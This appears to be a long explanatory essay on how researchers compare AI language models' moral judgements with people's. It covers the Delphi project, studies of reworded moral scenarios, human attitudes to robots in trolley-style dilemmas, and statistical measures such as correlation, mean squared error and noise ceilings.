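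Each model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the altered ones. When the wording changed, people's average rating for a scenario moved by 2.20 points, while the rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, moved by 0.42. For example, people gave 2.6 to campaigning for the release of wrongfully convicted prisoners and −1.35 when the prisoners were rightfully convicted. GPT-4o-mini gave 3.86 and 3.81.

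Schröder and colleagues conclude that LLMs generalise to similar text rather than to similar meaning. The size of the effect may be a poor guide to current systems, because the models tested are now old and some of the altered scenarios are odd, such as one in which somebody closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. Still, the experiment shows that a model's judgements can correlate almost perfectly with people's on familiar cases and agree poorly with them on slightly different ones.

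A more recent comparison, *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026), changed moral dilemmas in ways that should matter to people. In one dilemma, the only way to save some hostages is to kill a gang's leader. The altered versions spelled out the benefit of killing him, described the victims' suffering vividly, or made the hostages the decision-maker's own family. The researchers gave dilemmas of this kind to 22 LLMs, and 20 of those dilemmas to 132 people.

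All three changes made people more willing to break the moral rule. The family version had the largest effect, at 12.2 percentage points, and the spelled-out benefit had the smallest, at 8.3, but most of the LLMs responded most strongly to the benefit. Agreement with people on the unaltered dilemmas did not reliably predict whether a model's answers would shift as people's did. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the unaltered dilemmas, but its shifts matched theirs fairly well for two of the three changes. With only 20 dilemmas, a correlation below about 0.45 can't be distinguished from chance, and most of the correlations reported for individual models are below that.

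An AI can also give similar moral judgements to people's while attributing different motives to those involved. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, compared five LLMs with two groups of people who had judged a doctor in a case of fraudulent billing. The doctor either kept quiet or told the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Most of the models, like the people, rated the doctor more favourably for speaking up. In the smaller group, of 125 people, speaking up did not change how much participants thought the doctor wanted to help others, and it made the doctor seem more hostile. Every LLM rated the doctor's wish to help higher when the doctor spoke up, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points on a six-point scale.

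Given this difference, a tester might be able to separate people from the models by giving the doctor an old grudge against the colleague who sent the bills. People who saw more hostility in the doctor also tended to rate the doctor's character lower, and this link was weaker in four of the five models. The grudge might therefore lower people's ratings of the doctor's character more than the models' ratings. This is only a guess from correlations, but a tester who looked only at verdicts would have had no reason to make it.

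### What a theory would add

The guess about the grudge came from a small piece of theory, that people judge acts partly by the motives behind them. A fuller theory of moral judgement would help a tester in three ways.

A theory of how people make moral judgements would help in choosing test cases. Ying and colleagues describe what happens without such a theory in research on whether AI systems understand other people's minds. Many researchers have relied on a single puzzle about where a character will look for an object that someone moved while she was away, although a review of the psychological literature identified 220 tasks and measures for this ability. A moral test made up of hundreds of surprise-party cases that differ only in the cake would be equally narrow. With a theory that named the features people respond to, the tester would know to vary the wife's wishes instead of the cake.

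A theory would also help distinguish error from noise. People reverse some of their own verdicts within a week, so not every mismatch is the AI's mistake. Researchers can measure this variation without a theory, but it is harder to say what a particular disagreement means. Ying and colleagues point out that answers may vary because a case is truly ambiguous or because people understood the question differently. If half the raters take "Was it wrong?" to mean "Should he feel guilty?", an AI that agrees with the other half hasn't made a moral error.

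In a study by Machidon and colleagues, three recent models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI matched the majority verdict of human annotators on 88% to 89% of the scenarios. For everyday acts they judged wrong, annotators and models also chose which of ten principles the act violated, such as avoiding harm, honesty or respect. The researchers measured the overlap between a model and an annotator as the number of principles both chose, divided by the number at least one chose. The average overlap across all seven models in the study was 0.35.

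The overlap between two human annotators was only 0.42, so most of the apparent gap between models and people is ordinary human disagreement. Machidon and colleagues still found that models and people favoured different principles overall, and they warn that such models may generalise differently to new cases. The difference matters only if someone who sees disrespect in an act, where others see harm, would also judge other acts differently. Counting overlaps cannot settle that, and the stated reasons may not be what produced the verdicts.

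Finally, a theory could predict what people would think of new cases. Without one, testers have to ask them. They can't do that for every answer an AI gives to millions of users, so they have to assume that the answers they haven't checked resemble the ones they have. A good theory would let them rely less on this assumption.

### Comparing like with like

Some moral comparisons between people and machines are difficult even when both behave identically. *Doing the right thing for the right reason* (Mao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2023) notes that people's moral judgements often depend on intangible properties such as intention, which may have no counterpart in an AI. For example, people tend to think worse of someone who volunteers at a charity purely to impress a date than of someone who doesn't volunteer at all. A software agent that does the same work may have nothing that corresponds to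 either a sincere or a selfish motive, in which case a tester cannot say which kind of volunteer it resembles.

An adviser's motives matter to the husband because he relies on them to predict its next answer, even though he can use a good answer whatever lies behind it. If his friend recommends the lie because he enjoys watching couples quarrel, the husband would be unwise to consult him again, even though the advice happened to be right this time.

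People can't observe each other's intentions, so they infer them from behaviour. Mao and colleagues suggest that a tester could do the same with a machine. They propose making a good deed more burdensome and seeing who keeps doing it. On their test, one individual acts more morally than another if increasing the burden reduces its helping less, provided it still responds sensibly to burdens when nothing moral is at stake. This second condition excludes individuals that carry on with everything regardless of the burden.

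They tried this on programs that learn by trial and error to collect rewards in a simple computer game. A tall player can pick fruit from trees, while a short player needs help to reach it. A strip of desert separates the fruit the short player can eat from the rest, so helping takes longer as the desert widens. During training, the tall player's reward was

r′ = r − β × max(T − S, 0),

where r is its reward from eating fruit, T and S are the recent rewards of the tall and short players, and β sets how much the tall player loses by being better off. With β at 0.75, it went on helping more than with β at 0.5 as the desert grew. With β at 0.25, it stopped helping once there was a cost.

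The test therefore detected a difference that the researchers had built in. Mao and colleagues do not conclude that one player was more moral, because they had not yet measured how the players responded to costs when no one needed help. They suspect that the players would have behaved the same way if the short player had been removed from the game.

A test of this kind can put people and machines through the same procedure, but it still relies on some psychology. It assumes that people who act from moral motives are less easily deterred by having to make sacrifices, and that persistence indicates the same thing in a machine. If either assumption is false, a person and a machine could get the same score without being equally moral.

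### Trusting other people

If these doubts ruled out checking an AI, they would seem to rule out trusting anyone. The husband has no theory of how his sister reaches her moral judgements. He has heard her opinion on perhaps a few dozen lies, and those opinions are consistent with her listening for party words. Yet he would ask her advice about a kind of lie they have never discussed.

He can do this because he knows a lot about her besides her answers. She grew up being praised and scolded for much the same things as he was. She has been lied to, and she knows how it feels to be embarrassed in front of a crowd. She might misjudge how his wife would react, but she is very unlikely to think that the word "balloons" excuses a lie. Her human make-up and upbringing exclude most of the absurd rules that would also fit her past answers.

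Mancoridis and colleagues give this reply a mathematical form. They treat an understanding of a concept as a function f that labels every possible example as correct or incorrect, with f* as the true labelling. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so the set of human understandings, F_h, is small. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions S such that, for any f in F_h,

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

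People can answer every keystone question correctly only if they understand the concept correctly, so a short exam can be a good test of a person. It is an equally good test of an LLM if the ways LLMs can understand the concept, F_l, are the same as the human ways. But if LLMs can misunderstand things in ways that no person would, an LLM can pass the exam without grasping the concept. In the party example, a few well-chosen questions might be enough to test the sister, but not a machine that could be System B.

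To see whether LLMs have such unfamiliar misunderstandings, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The models were then asked to produce and edit examples of the concepts they had defined correctly, and they failed 40% of the time on each task. The concepts were not moral ones, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also assumed that a person who can define a concept can use it, which is doubtful for some of these tasks, since many students can define a sonnet but not write one.

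The rule of three can express the same reply. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that prior knowledge is especially valuable when an event has not yet occurred in the data. Suppose the husband's knowledge of people in general is equivalent to 2,700 earlier cases without a mismatch, a figure invented for illustration. After 300 matching answers from his sister, the bound on her mismatch rate is then about 3/3,000, or 0.1%, instead of 1%. For an unfamiliar kind of machine, he has only the 300 answers, so the bound stays at 1%. Someone who overestimates how much people have in common will trust a stranger too much.

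The reply has limits, because people also trust each other on the basis of reputation and because they can hold an adviser to account. An LLM can build a reputation too, and since it answers millions of questions, its record can be far longer than any human adviser's. But a long record helps most with the kinds of question it contains. When a new kind comes up, the husband can still rely on his sister because of their shared humanity.

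People appear to extend this kind of trust to machines anyway. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of how people use an LLM's right and wrong answers to judge where else it will succeed. People did this in consistent ways across 79 tasks. But when mistakes mattered a lot, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their strengths were not where people expected.

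### Does training on human text restore the inference?

LLMs are partly familiar to us because they learn from what people write. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) points out that these people have human moral psychology, including emotions that affect their judgements. An LLM that learns to predict their writing might pick up the same habits of judgement. If so, the ways it might misunderstand would be close to human ones, and a modest sample of its answers would tell us more than the same sample from a wholly unfamiliar machine.

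*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* cites earlier work in which larger models matched people's moral and political values more closely. But it also cites findings that LLMs may endorse a principle and then judge concrete cases differently, or change their justifications to suit the apparent identity of the person asking. People do both too, so neither habit proves that a model's judgement is unlike a person's.

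The emotion study tests this more directly, by measuring how emotion affected seven models' judgements of everyday situations and claims about what people deserve. Emotion systematically shifted the models' verdicts, but human participants did not show the same shifts. The human result fits Landy and Goodwin's finding that disgust from an unrelated source barely affects moral judgement. Training on human text gave the models a sensitivity to emotion that people lack. This may be because writers mention strong feelings mostly when they are already condemning or praising something, which would make the link between emotion and verdict stronger in text than in people's judgements.

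In Schröder and colleagues' experiment, extra training on human data made no visible difference to how well an LLM handled scenarios whose meaning had been changed. The experiment included CENTAUR, an LLM that its developers had trained further on about 10 million responses from people in 160 psychology experiments. On the altered scenarios, CENTAUR's ratings had a correlation of 0.61 with people's, compared with 0.64 for the model it was built from.

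One reason to expect such gaps is that training rewards a model for producing the right text, whatever process produces it. The training data constrain what a model does in situations that people have often described, but constrain it less elsewhere. Later training on human feedback adds constraints only on the answers that annotators see. Schröder and colleagues also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. The proof implies that some mismatches must exist, but it doesn't establish how common they are or whether anyone would ever ask the questions that reveal them.

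The strength of the inference therefore depends on the question. People have written a lot about unwelcome surprise parties, so an LLM has probably learned that the wife's dread of them matters, and the husband has some reason to trust its advice. But hardly anyone has written about workmen who draw lots for a place above a trap door. Someone who asked about them would have little evidence that the answer was right, except the LLM's record with other dilemmas.

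## Whose judgement should an AI be compared with?

As the surprise party example showed, whether an LLM agrees with people depends on which people the testers ask. They could compare its judgement with the majority view among paid online workers, the views of a representative sample, the full spread of opinion, the views of moral philosophers, the husband's own view, or what people would think after reflection, but each of these standards can mislead.

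### Delphi and the crowd

In October 2021 the US-based Allen Institute for AI put a system called Delphi online. Visitors typed in an act and received a short verdict. Ignoring a phone call from a friend was "rude", for example, but ignoring one from a friend "with whom I just had a fight" was "ok".

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) describe how they built Delphi in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They took a Google language model that had already been given extra training on common-sense questions and trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, called the Commonsense Norm Bank. About 87% of the examples came from some 292,000 rules of thumb, such as that it's rude to run a blender at 5 a.m. Paid online workers (crowd workers) wrote these rules after reading situations from places like the Dear Abby advice column and a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly.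 The researchers then used software to reword the rules, for instance turning "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", which Delphi had to reject. The examples therefore contain far fewer than 1.7 million separate human opinions.

The researchers tested Delphi on examples they had held back from training. Delphi had to label each act good, bad or discretionary (up to the individual). It gave the same label as the collection in 80.4% of cases. When the researchers treated "good" and "discretionary" as one label, the figure rose to 93.5%, so about two-thirds of Delphi's errors came from confusing those two. Whether an act is admirable or merely allowed can matter morally, though the researchers point out that the boundary is often unclear.

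Delphi's headline figure of 92.8% measures how acceptable people found its written verdicts. Three crowd workers judged whether each verdict was plausible, and the majority view counted.

A majority of three is also a shaky guide to what most people think. Suppose 60% of a population considers an act wrong. The probability that at least two of three randomly chosen people will say so is

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648,

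so the official answer would be the minority's about 35% of the time. If 90% of the population agrees, that happens only about 3% of the time. Three workers are probably enough for the surprise party, but not for a subject that divides people, such as euthanasia.

The workers were also mostly educated, white and American, as Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, the revised account of the project. Delphi classed eating with the left hand in India as normal, although people there consider it unclean.

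According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors to Delphi's website soon got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts with little trouble, and within days the site carried a disclaimer. Delphi also rated it "okay" to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but "wasteful" to spend $15 billion. The Norm Bank contained few questions about genocide for the greater good, so Delphi's good scores were little evidence of how it would answer them.

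### Describing opinion and giving verdicts

Jiang and colleagues presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, the study of what people think is right, rather than normative ethics, the study of what is right. Talat, Blix and colleagues replied in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that a system that produces moral verdicts is normative whatever its makers intend. Delphi gave answers such as "It's wrong", which tell the reader what not to do, whereas "Most of the people we asked would call this wrong" would report an opinion.

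Philosophers call the gap between such statements the is–ought problem. Myers and Everett (2026) explain in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?* that no set of facts yields an "ought" without an appeal to some value or goal. Concluding "it's wrong" from the Norm Bank would require the further premise that people ought to avoid whatever most crowd workers condemn, which few people would accept.

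Talat and colleagues also saw a conflict in the project's aims. Jiang and colleagues considered the variety of opinions in their data a strength. That variety is useful for describing what people think, since people disagree, but a system that gives one verdict on each act cannot follow conflicting opinions without contradicting itself.

In *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, a later version of their critique, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) compare Delphi with a contest to guess the weight of an ox, in which the average guess was very close to the true weight. They think morality should not be treated this way, because anyone can check an ox's weight, whereas a moral question has no single answer that people can verify. Someone who believes in objective moral truths might dispute this, but averaging would still be unsafe. It worked for the ox because the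 high and low guesses cancelled out. A prejudice that most people share pushes their answers in the same direction, so averaging does not remove it.

Talat and colleagues give homophobia in the 20th century as one example. A system trained on American opinion in the 1950s would have condemned gay couples, and crowd workers of the time would have given it a high score. Many people who held that opinion later rejected it, so the majority was wrong by its own later standards. Talat and colleagues argue that such changes come about through debate, and that Delphi offers nobody to debate with. They use the term "populism without democracy" because the crowd workers have no control over how the system uses their answers, and nobody in particular is accountable for its verdicts.

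Jiang and colleagues maintain that Delphi predicts what its participants would say and does not prescribe moral truths. They do not necessarily endorse the judgements they released, and they write that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on everyday decisions. Their wording has also become more careful. In the earlier paper, they wrote that Delphi "predicts the correct judgment" 92.8% of the time, but in the 2025 version they wrote that its predictions "match the judgement labels annotated by crowdworkers" at that rate.

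This is a good defence of Delphi as a research instrument. It works less well for a public website that answers "it's wrong", because a visitor can't tell whose opinion the answer predicts. An answer such as "about 90% of American crowd workers would accept this" would have answered much of the objection.

Jiang and colleagues' own fixes for Delphi also go beyond describing people's judgements. They follow the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 that one could find people's moral principles by looking for patterns in their judgements of many cases. Twenty years later he added that principles of justice should in turn correct those judgements. Philosophers call this two-way adjustment reflective equilibrium. Jiang and colleagues accept that Delphi supplies only the patterns. To look for prejudice, they took their standard from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of from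 a crowd. They combined 38 rights from the Declaration with 213 kinds of people, producing about 8,000 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and counted every disagreement as bias. Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of the statements.

Researchers also combined Delphi with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". This raised accuracy by 3.7% on provocative questions from the website but lowered it by 2.0% on the ordinary crowd judgements in the Norm Bank, a drop the researchers considered small.

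### Samples, experts and users

A representative sample would correct for a crowd with too many white people, Americans or Reddit users. An AI that agreed with such a sample would give the answers most people in the country would give, but those answers may still be unjust. Talat and colleagues note that in some parts of Europe most people hold anti-Roma views. An AI that approved of refusing to rent a flat to a Roma family might match even a perfectly representative sample there.

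Comparing an AI with the whole range of human opinion avoids having to declare one answer correct, which matters when people can reasonably disagree. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway mine train that will kill the four miners on board unless it switches to a side rail, where it will kill one person. Diverting the train was permissible according to 66.8% of participants and impermissible according to the other 33.2%. Neither group necessarily overlooked anything, since someone can know that four deaths are more than one and still object to killing an uninvolved man. But a test that treated "permissible" as the correct answer would mark about a third of the participants wrong.

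The size of a minority doesn't show whether its view is reasonable. In a town where most people would refuse to rent to a Roma family, those who would rent to them are the minority. Somebody has to examine the reasons on each side to tell reasonable disagreement from prejudice.

An AI can also match the spread of human answers to each question while combining the answers in ways that people rarely do. In Chen and Xie's study, 33.2% of participants said that diverting the train was impermissible and 71.4% said that the train should change track, but only 8.9% said both. An AI that answered the two questions independently, in the same proportions, would say both 0.332 × 0.714 = 23.7% of the time.

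Moral philosophers know the arguments, so agreement with them suggests that a verdict can withstand informed objections. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order in which cases are presented influences philosophers' judgements as much as other academics'. So whether an AI matches a panel of philosophers on the footbridge case might depend on whether they read it first or last.

Agreement with philosophers can also hide which theory an AI's answers follow. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022), a study of Delphi, gives an example. A utilitarian and a deontologist, who judges acts by rules and duties, would probably agree that killing four people is worse than killing one, but they would disagree about whether it is acceptable to kill one to save four.

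Other kinds of expert are useful when a verdict depends on facts. Delphi's answer about drinking coffee while pregnant was "you shouldn't", and some of its developers judged this approximately correct. Talat and colleagues pointed out that researchers disagree about the risk and that the American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists advises moderation. Experts can also list the considerations a good answer should mention, without giving a verdict themselves.

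The husband might want an AI that judges as he does. A match with his judgements would show that the AI reflects his values, and Jiang and colleagues suggest that people could adjust the rules in their combined system to suit their own moral preferences. But most moral questions involve other people. If a landlord sees nothing wrong with turning away Roma tenants, an AI matched to him would agree, and the families he turned away would be harmed.

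One reason to compare an AI with what people would think after reflection is that reflection can correct for haste, prejudice and the effects of wording. However, nobody can observe where reflection would end. Testers can ask people to think longer, but they have to stop somewhere, and two careful people may reach different conclusions. Reflection also starts from the beliefs of its time. Talat and colleagues quote John Stuart Mill, who observed that a belief almost no one in one age could escape may seem absurd to a later age. For example, a thoughtful slave owner in 1800 could have made his principles consistent with his conduct by concluding that some people are fit to be owned, and an AI that matched his considered view would have shared his error.

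### Should a machine do what a person would do?

Testers usually score an AI against human answers to questions about what people do. Much of the Norm Bank, for example, consists of opinions about friends, parents and colleagues. Yet researchers have used Delphi, which was trained on the Norm Bank, to steer a software agent away from harmful actions in a text-based game. This assumes that the norms people apply to each other also apply to machines.

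Chen and Xie used the mine train to test that assumption. They distinguish how a person ought to act, how an AI ought to act in the same situation, and how a designer ought to program the AI. Each participant read one of four versions of the story. In one, a repairman stood at the switch. In another, an "advanced state-of-the-art repair robot" stood there. A third added that the company's engineers had programmed the robot. In the fourth, the engineers had also programmed the robot, but participants judged whether it was permissible for the engineers to program it to divert the train, and whether they should.

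| Whom participants judged | May divert the train | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programming mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers, for programming the robot to divert it | 62.9% | 65.3% |

When the story left out the engineers, participants were equally likely to call the act permissible for the robot and for the repairman. Slightly more participants thought the robot should divert the train than thought the repairman should, but the 5.6 percentage point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.143). With roughly 250 people in each group, the result is compatible with a real gap of up to about 13 points, so it doesn't prove that people apply the same norms to both.

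Approval fell when the story mentioned the engineers. The share of participants who thought the robot was permitted to divert the train was 9.2 percentage points lower for the programmed robot than for the robot with no stated origin (p = 0.029), and the share who thought it should was 10.4 points lower (p = 0.008). The largest gap was on what should happen, where approval was 13.4 points lower for the engineers than for the robot with no stated origin (p = 0.001).

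These results call for some caution. Participants were not significantly less likely to say "should" about either the programmed robot or the engineers than about the repairman. The two versions that mention programming can also be compared with the two that don't in eight ways, and each extra comparison raises the odds of getting a low p-value by chance. A common correction would divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by eight, and only the 13.4-point gap would pass it. A clear majority still favoured diverting the train in every version.

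Chen and Xie suggest two explanations for the drop. People may dislike turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, which the engineers do when they decide in advance for all future trains. Or they may dislike giving such a decision to a machine at all. Among participants who judged the programmed robot, 12.4% objected in comments that robots lack moral agency, compared with 7.6% for the robot with no stated origin. Only 5.6% of those who judged the engineers did so, although the same robot was at the switch. An LLM sorted these comments, and the researchers treat the results as tentative.

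Researchers could separate the explanations by asking people about a company manual that orders human repairmen always to divert the train. If people disliked the manual as much as the program, they would probably be objecting to the rule. Researchers could also vary how the robot learned what to do. Chen and Xie did not specify whether the engineers wrote explicit instructions or trained the robot on examples, and people might judge developers less strictly for behaviour that emerged from training, as it does in LLMs.

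Chen and Xie review earlier studies that did find different norms for people and machines in some situations. When one person's death was the means of saving others, more participants thought a robot should sacrifice that person than thought a human should. When resources were scarce, people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness above the total benefit. They also blamed robots more than humans for failing to act. Myers and Everett cite other research in which people judged a machine's decisions differently depending on how competent it seemed or what it looked like.

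### Matching human conduct and being acceptable

If people apply different norms to machines, an AI can do what a person would do and still be unacceptable. If a repairman freezes at the switch, onlookers may forgive him because they can imagine his fear. A robot trained to imitate repairmen might freeze just as often, and people would probably blame it more. Similarly, people deciding between the kidney patients themselves might choose the one who would gain more years of life, yet prefer an AI that gave both an equal chance.

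This matters most when people are closely divided. A drop of ten points still left most participants in favour of diverting the mine train. But if 55% of people approved of an act by a human, the same drop would leave 45% in favour when a machine did it, and the majority verdict would change. On close questions, testers therefore have to ask people about the machine's act, rather than assume that judgements about a human's act also apply to it.

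Researchers also have to decide how much to tell people about the AI. People who accept an AI while picturing an independent robot may approve of it less once they think about who programmed it. The better-informed judgement is arguably preferable, since every real robot has designers. But mentioning the designers may lead people to give them more weight than they would after thinking about the whole case.

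In the surprise party case, too, a survey about the husband's lie would not reveal two objections people may have to an AI telling it. Nine in ten people accept the lie from him, but some of them may object if his software agent tells it for him. Others may accept this one lie but not want a company to build agents that deceive people whenever a party is involved.

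## How closely do AI verdicts agree with people's?

Once researchers have chosen whose judgements to compare an AI with, they need a way to measure agreement. The same answers can look almost perfect on one measure and poor on another.

Snoswell and colleagues surveyed 69 papers, published between 2020 and mid-2025, that tested the moral competence of LLMs. In 75% of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with reference judgements, usually human answers treated as correct. In 41%, they checked whether a model's verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions. They assessed whether verdicts were reasonable, regardless of whether they matched a reference, in only 15%. Some papers used more than one measure.

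ETHICS, a dataset that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, is an early example of scoring models against reference judgements. It contains short scenarios about justice, duty, virtue, wellbeing and everyday morality, which crowd workers helped to label. The researchers filtered the examples to make it harder for a model to succeed by relying on telltale words. Later tests have used more complicated cases, but 66 of the 69 papers in the survey still relied on fixed sets of questions. Such questions and their answers may have been in a model's training text.

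Consistency is easier to test than agreement with people because it requires no human answers. But a model that called every act wrong would be perfectly consistent, so testing for consistency can't replace comparing the model's verdicts with people's.

Snoswell and colleagues' deeper objection to reference judgements is that reasonable people disagree on most complex moral questions, so researchers have to combine many people's answers, and the combined answers may be inconsistent. Suppose three people consider the surprise party. They agree that the husband's lie is acceptable if, and only if, his wife will enjoy the party and her enjoyment would justify lying. Ann accepts both conditions, so she accepts the lie. Bob rejects the lie because he thinks the wife will enjoy the party but that her enjoyment wouldn't justify lying. Carla rejects it because she thinks enjoyment would justify lying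 but that the wife will hate the party. Two of the three people accept each condition, but two reject the lie. An AI that matched the majority on all three questions would therefore contradict itself, although none of the three people does.

They would prefer to test whether an AI meets the standards people expect of each other in a society with many moral views: its verdicts fall within an acceptable range, it gives adequate reasons for them, it treats similar cases similarly, and its mistakes are at least reasonable. But most of the evidence so far comes from comparing AI ratings with human ones.

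### Correlation and distance

In 2023, Danica Dillion and colleagues had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, rate 464 moral scenarios from earlier psychological studies. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to seriously harming someone. According to Schröder and colleagues, who describe the study, the model's ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

A correlation of 1 sounds like perfect agreement, but it only means that two sets of numbers lie on a rising straight line. Suppose people rate five acts 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 on a nine-point scale, and a model rates them 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The formula for the correlation is

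r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²],

where x and y are the two ratings of each act, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. Both averages are 5, so the top of the fraction is 8 + 2 + 0 + 2 + 8 = 20. The bottom is √(10 × 40) = 20, and the correlation is exactly 1. Yet the model's ratings differ from people's by 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2 points, an average gap of 1.2. The model ranks the acts as people do but exaggerates how good or bad they are.

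A high correlation is also easy to get when a test mixes obviously good acts with obviously bad ones. Schröder and colleagues published people's average ratings of their 30 original scenarios, on a scale from −4 to +4. People rated 16 of the acts clearly ethical, such as rescuing an injured kitten from a tree, and the other 14 clearly unethical, such as shaking a crying baby until it suffered brain damage. A rule that gave +4 to every act in the first group and −4 to every act in the second would give copying a classmate's exam answers the same score as shaking the baby. Its scores would still have a correlation of 0.99 with people's average ratings, as high as GPT-4o-mini's correlation in the experiment.

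GPT-4o-mini may have learned much more than this rule, but the correlation between its ratings and people's doesn't show that it has. Its ratings were also more extreme. In the published averages, its rating was further from zero than people's in 29 of the 30 scenarios, and the average gap was about 0.9 points.

A larger comparison found the same tendency. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes research in which Matthew Grizzard and colleagues asked 940 people to rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. They then compared the average ratings with predictions from two OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 and the newer GPT-4o. The predictions correlated highly with people's ratings but differed clearly from them in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral acts as better than people did, and bad acts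 as worse.

One model used only nine different scores for the 60 situations and the other used 16, while people's average ratings had 57 different values. This may be partly because an average over hundreds of people can fall almost anywhere, while a single answer is often a round number. But the models also gave identical scores to situations that people rated very differently, and rounding is unlikely to explain all of these ties.

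### The noise ceiling

A gap between a model's verdicts and people's is hard to interpret without knowing how small it could have been. If 70% of people call an act acceptable and 30% call it unacceptable, no single verdict can agree with more than 70% of them. This limit is called the noise ceiling. For a test with several questions, it is the average size of the majority across the questions. If the majorities are 95%, 70% and 55%, the best possible set of verdicts agrees with people 73% of the time.

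Researchers can avoid this limit by scoring a model against the majority verdict, which it can match every time. But this score counts a mismatch on the 55% question as heavily as one on the 95% question, even though nearly half of people agree with the model in the first case.

Correlations have a ceiling too. The reliability of a measure is the correlation we would expect between two equally good repetitions of it. If people's ratings have reliability R₁ and the model's have reliability R₂, the expected correlation between them is

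r(observed) = r(true) × √(R₁ × R₂),

where r(true) is the correlation without any random error. Since r(true) cannot exceed 1, the observed correlation cannot exceed √(R₁ × R₂), apart from chance variation in a particular sample. If people's ratings have a reliability of 0.81 and the model always gives the same answers, the ceiling is √0.81 = 0.9.

Averaging raises this ceiling. Suppose the ratings of any two people have a correlation of 0.5. If we treat their differences as noise, one person's ratings have a reliability of 0.5, and a perfectly stable model can reach a correlation of at most √0.5 = 0.71 with that person. The average of n people has a reliability of

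nR / [1 + (n − 1)R],

where R is the reliability for one person. With 50 people this is 0.98, so the ceiling rises to 0.99. A near-perfect correlation with an average therefore says little about how well a model would match the judgement of any particular person. It's also possible for a model to agree with someone better than that person's neighbour does (0.71 against 0.5), simply because the model's answers are closer to the average.

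This helps to explain an apparently superhuman result. In *Beyond Human Judgment*, Skorski and Landowska (2025) gave Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick more than 100,000 texts from social media, news and forums, and had them label which of the five moral foundations, such as care or loyalty, each text expressed. Nearly 700 people had labelled the same texts, and the models usually ranked in the top quarter among these annotators.

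Skorski and Landowska used a statistical model to work out the most probable label for each text, rather than treating the majority's label as correct. The model estimates how often each annotator notices moral content and how often they see it where there is none. On average, people missed about 53% of the moral content and marked it in about 10% of cases where it was absent. Suppose three such annotators read a text that is equally likely, beforehand, to express loyalty or not, and only one marks it as expressing loyalty. The probability that this annotator marks it and the other two don't is 0.47 × 0.53² = 0.132 if the text expresses loyalty, and 0.10 × 0.90² = 0.081 if it doesn't. The text therefore has a 62% chance of expressing loyalty, even though most of the annotators didn't mark it.

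By this standard, the AI models missed 19% of the moral content and reported moral content in 16% of the cases that had none. The method suits a question like "Does this tweet appeal to loyalty?", which some readers may answer more accurately than others. It would be risky for "Is this act wrong?", because the statistical model would treat a minority with different values as unreliable annotators, and an AI that shared the majority's values would look more accurate than that minority.

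### Newer models and new scenarios

The 2023 result came from one old model and from scenarios that may have been in its training text. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*. They rewrote 72 of the original scenarios to change how much help or harm each involved, how vulnerable the victim was, or whether the act was intentional. They then asked 727 people, who resembled the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, to rate the scenarios from −4 to +4. Four LLMs also rated them: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen-3-32B, an open model.

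Across all 144 scenarios, the models' ratings correlated strongly with people's average ratings, from 0.93 for GPT-3.5 to 0.97 for GPT-5. The correlations were 0.97 to 0.98 on the original scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the rewritten ones. The drop is small, so memorised answers cannot explain most of the agreement.

The researchers also reported the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps. It was 1.92 for GPT-3.5, 1.37 for GPT-4o-mini, 1.00 for GPT-5 and 0.57 for Qwen. The square roots of these figures give the typical error in points on the scale, which was about 1.4 for GPT-3.5, 1.0 for GPT-5 and 0.75 for Qwen. GPT-5 had the highest correlation, but Qwen's ratings were closer to people's.

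To estimate how small the error could be, Dillion and colleagues repeatedly split the human participants into two halves and compared the halves' average ratings, which differed by 0.23 points on average. They point out that even this gap was statistically significant, so a significant difference between a model and people need not matter in practice. That is true, but the models' typical errors were several times larger than 0.23 points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because squaring gives extra weight to large errors, but that is unlikely to explain such a big difference.

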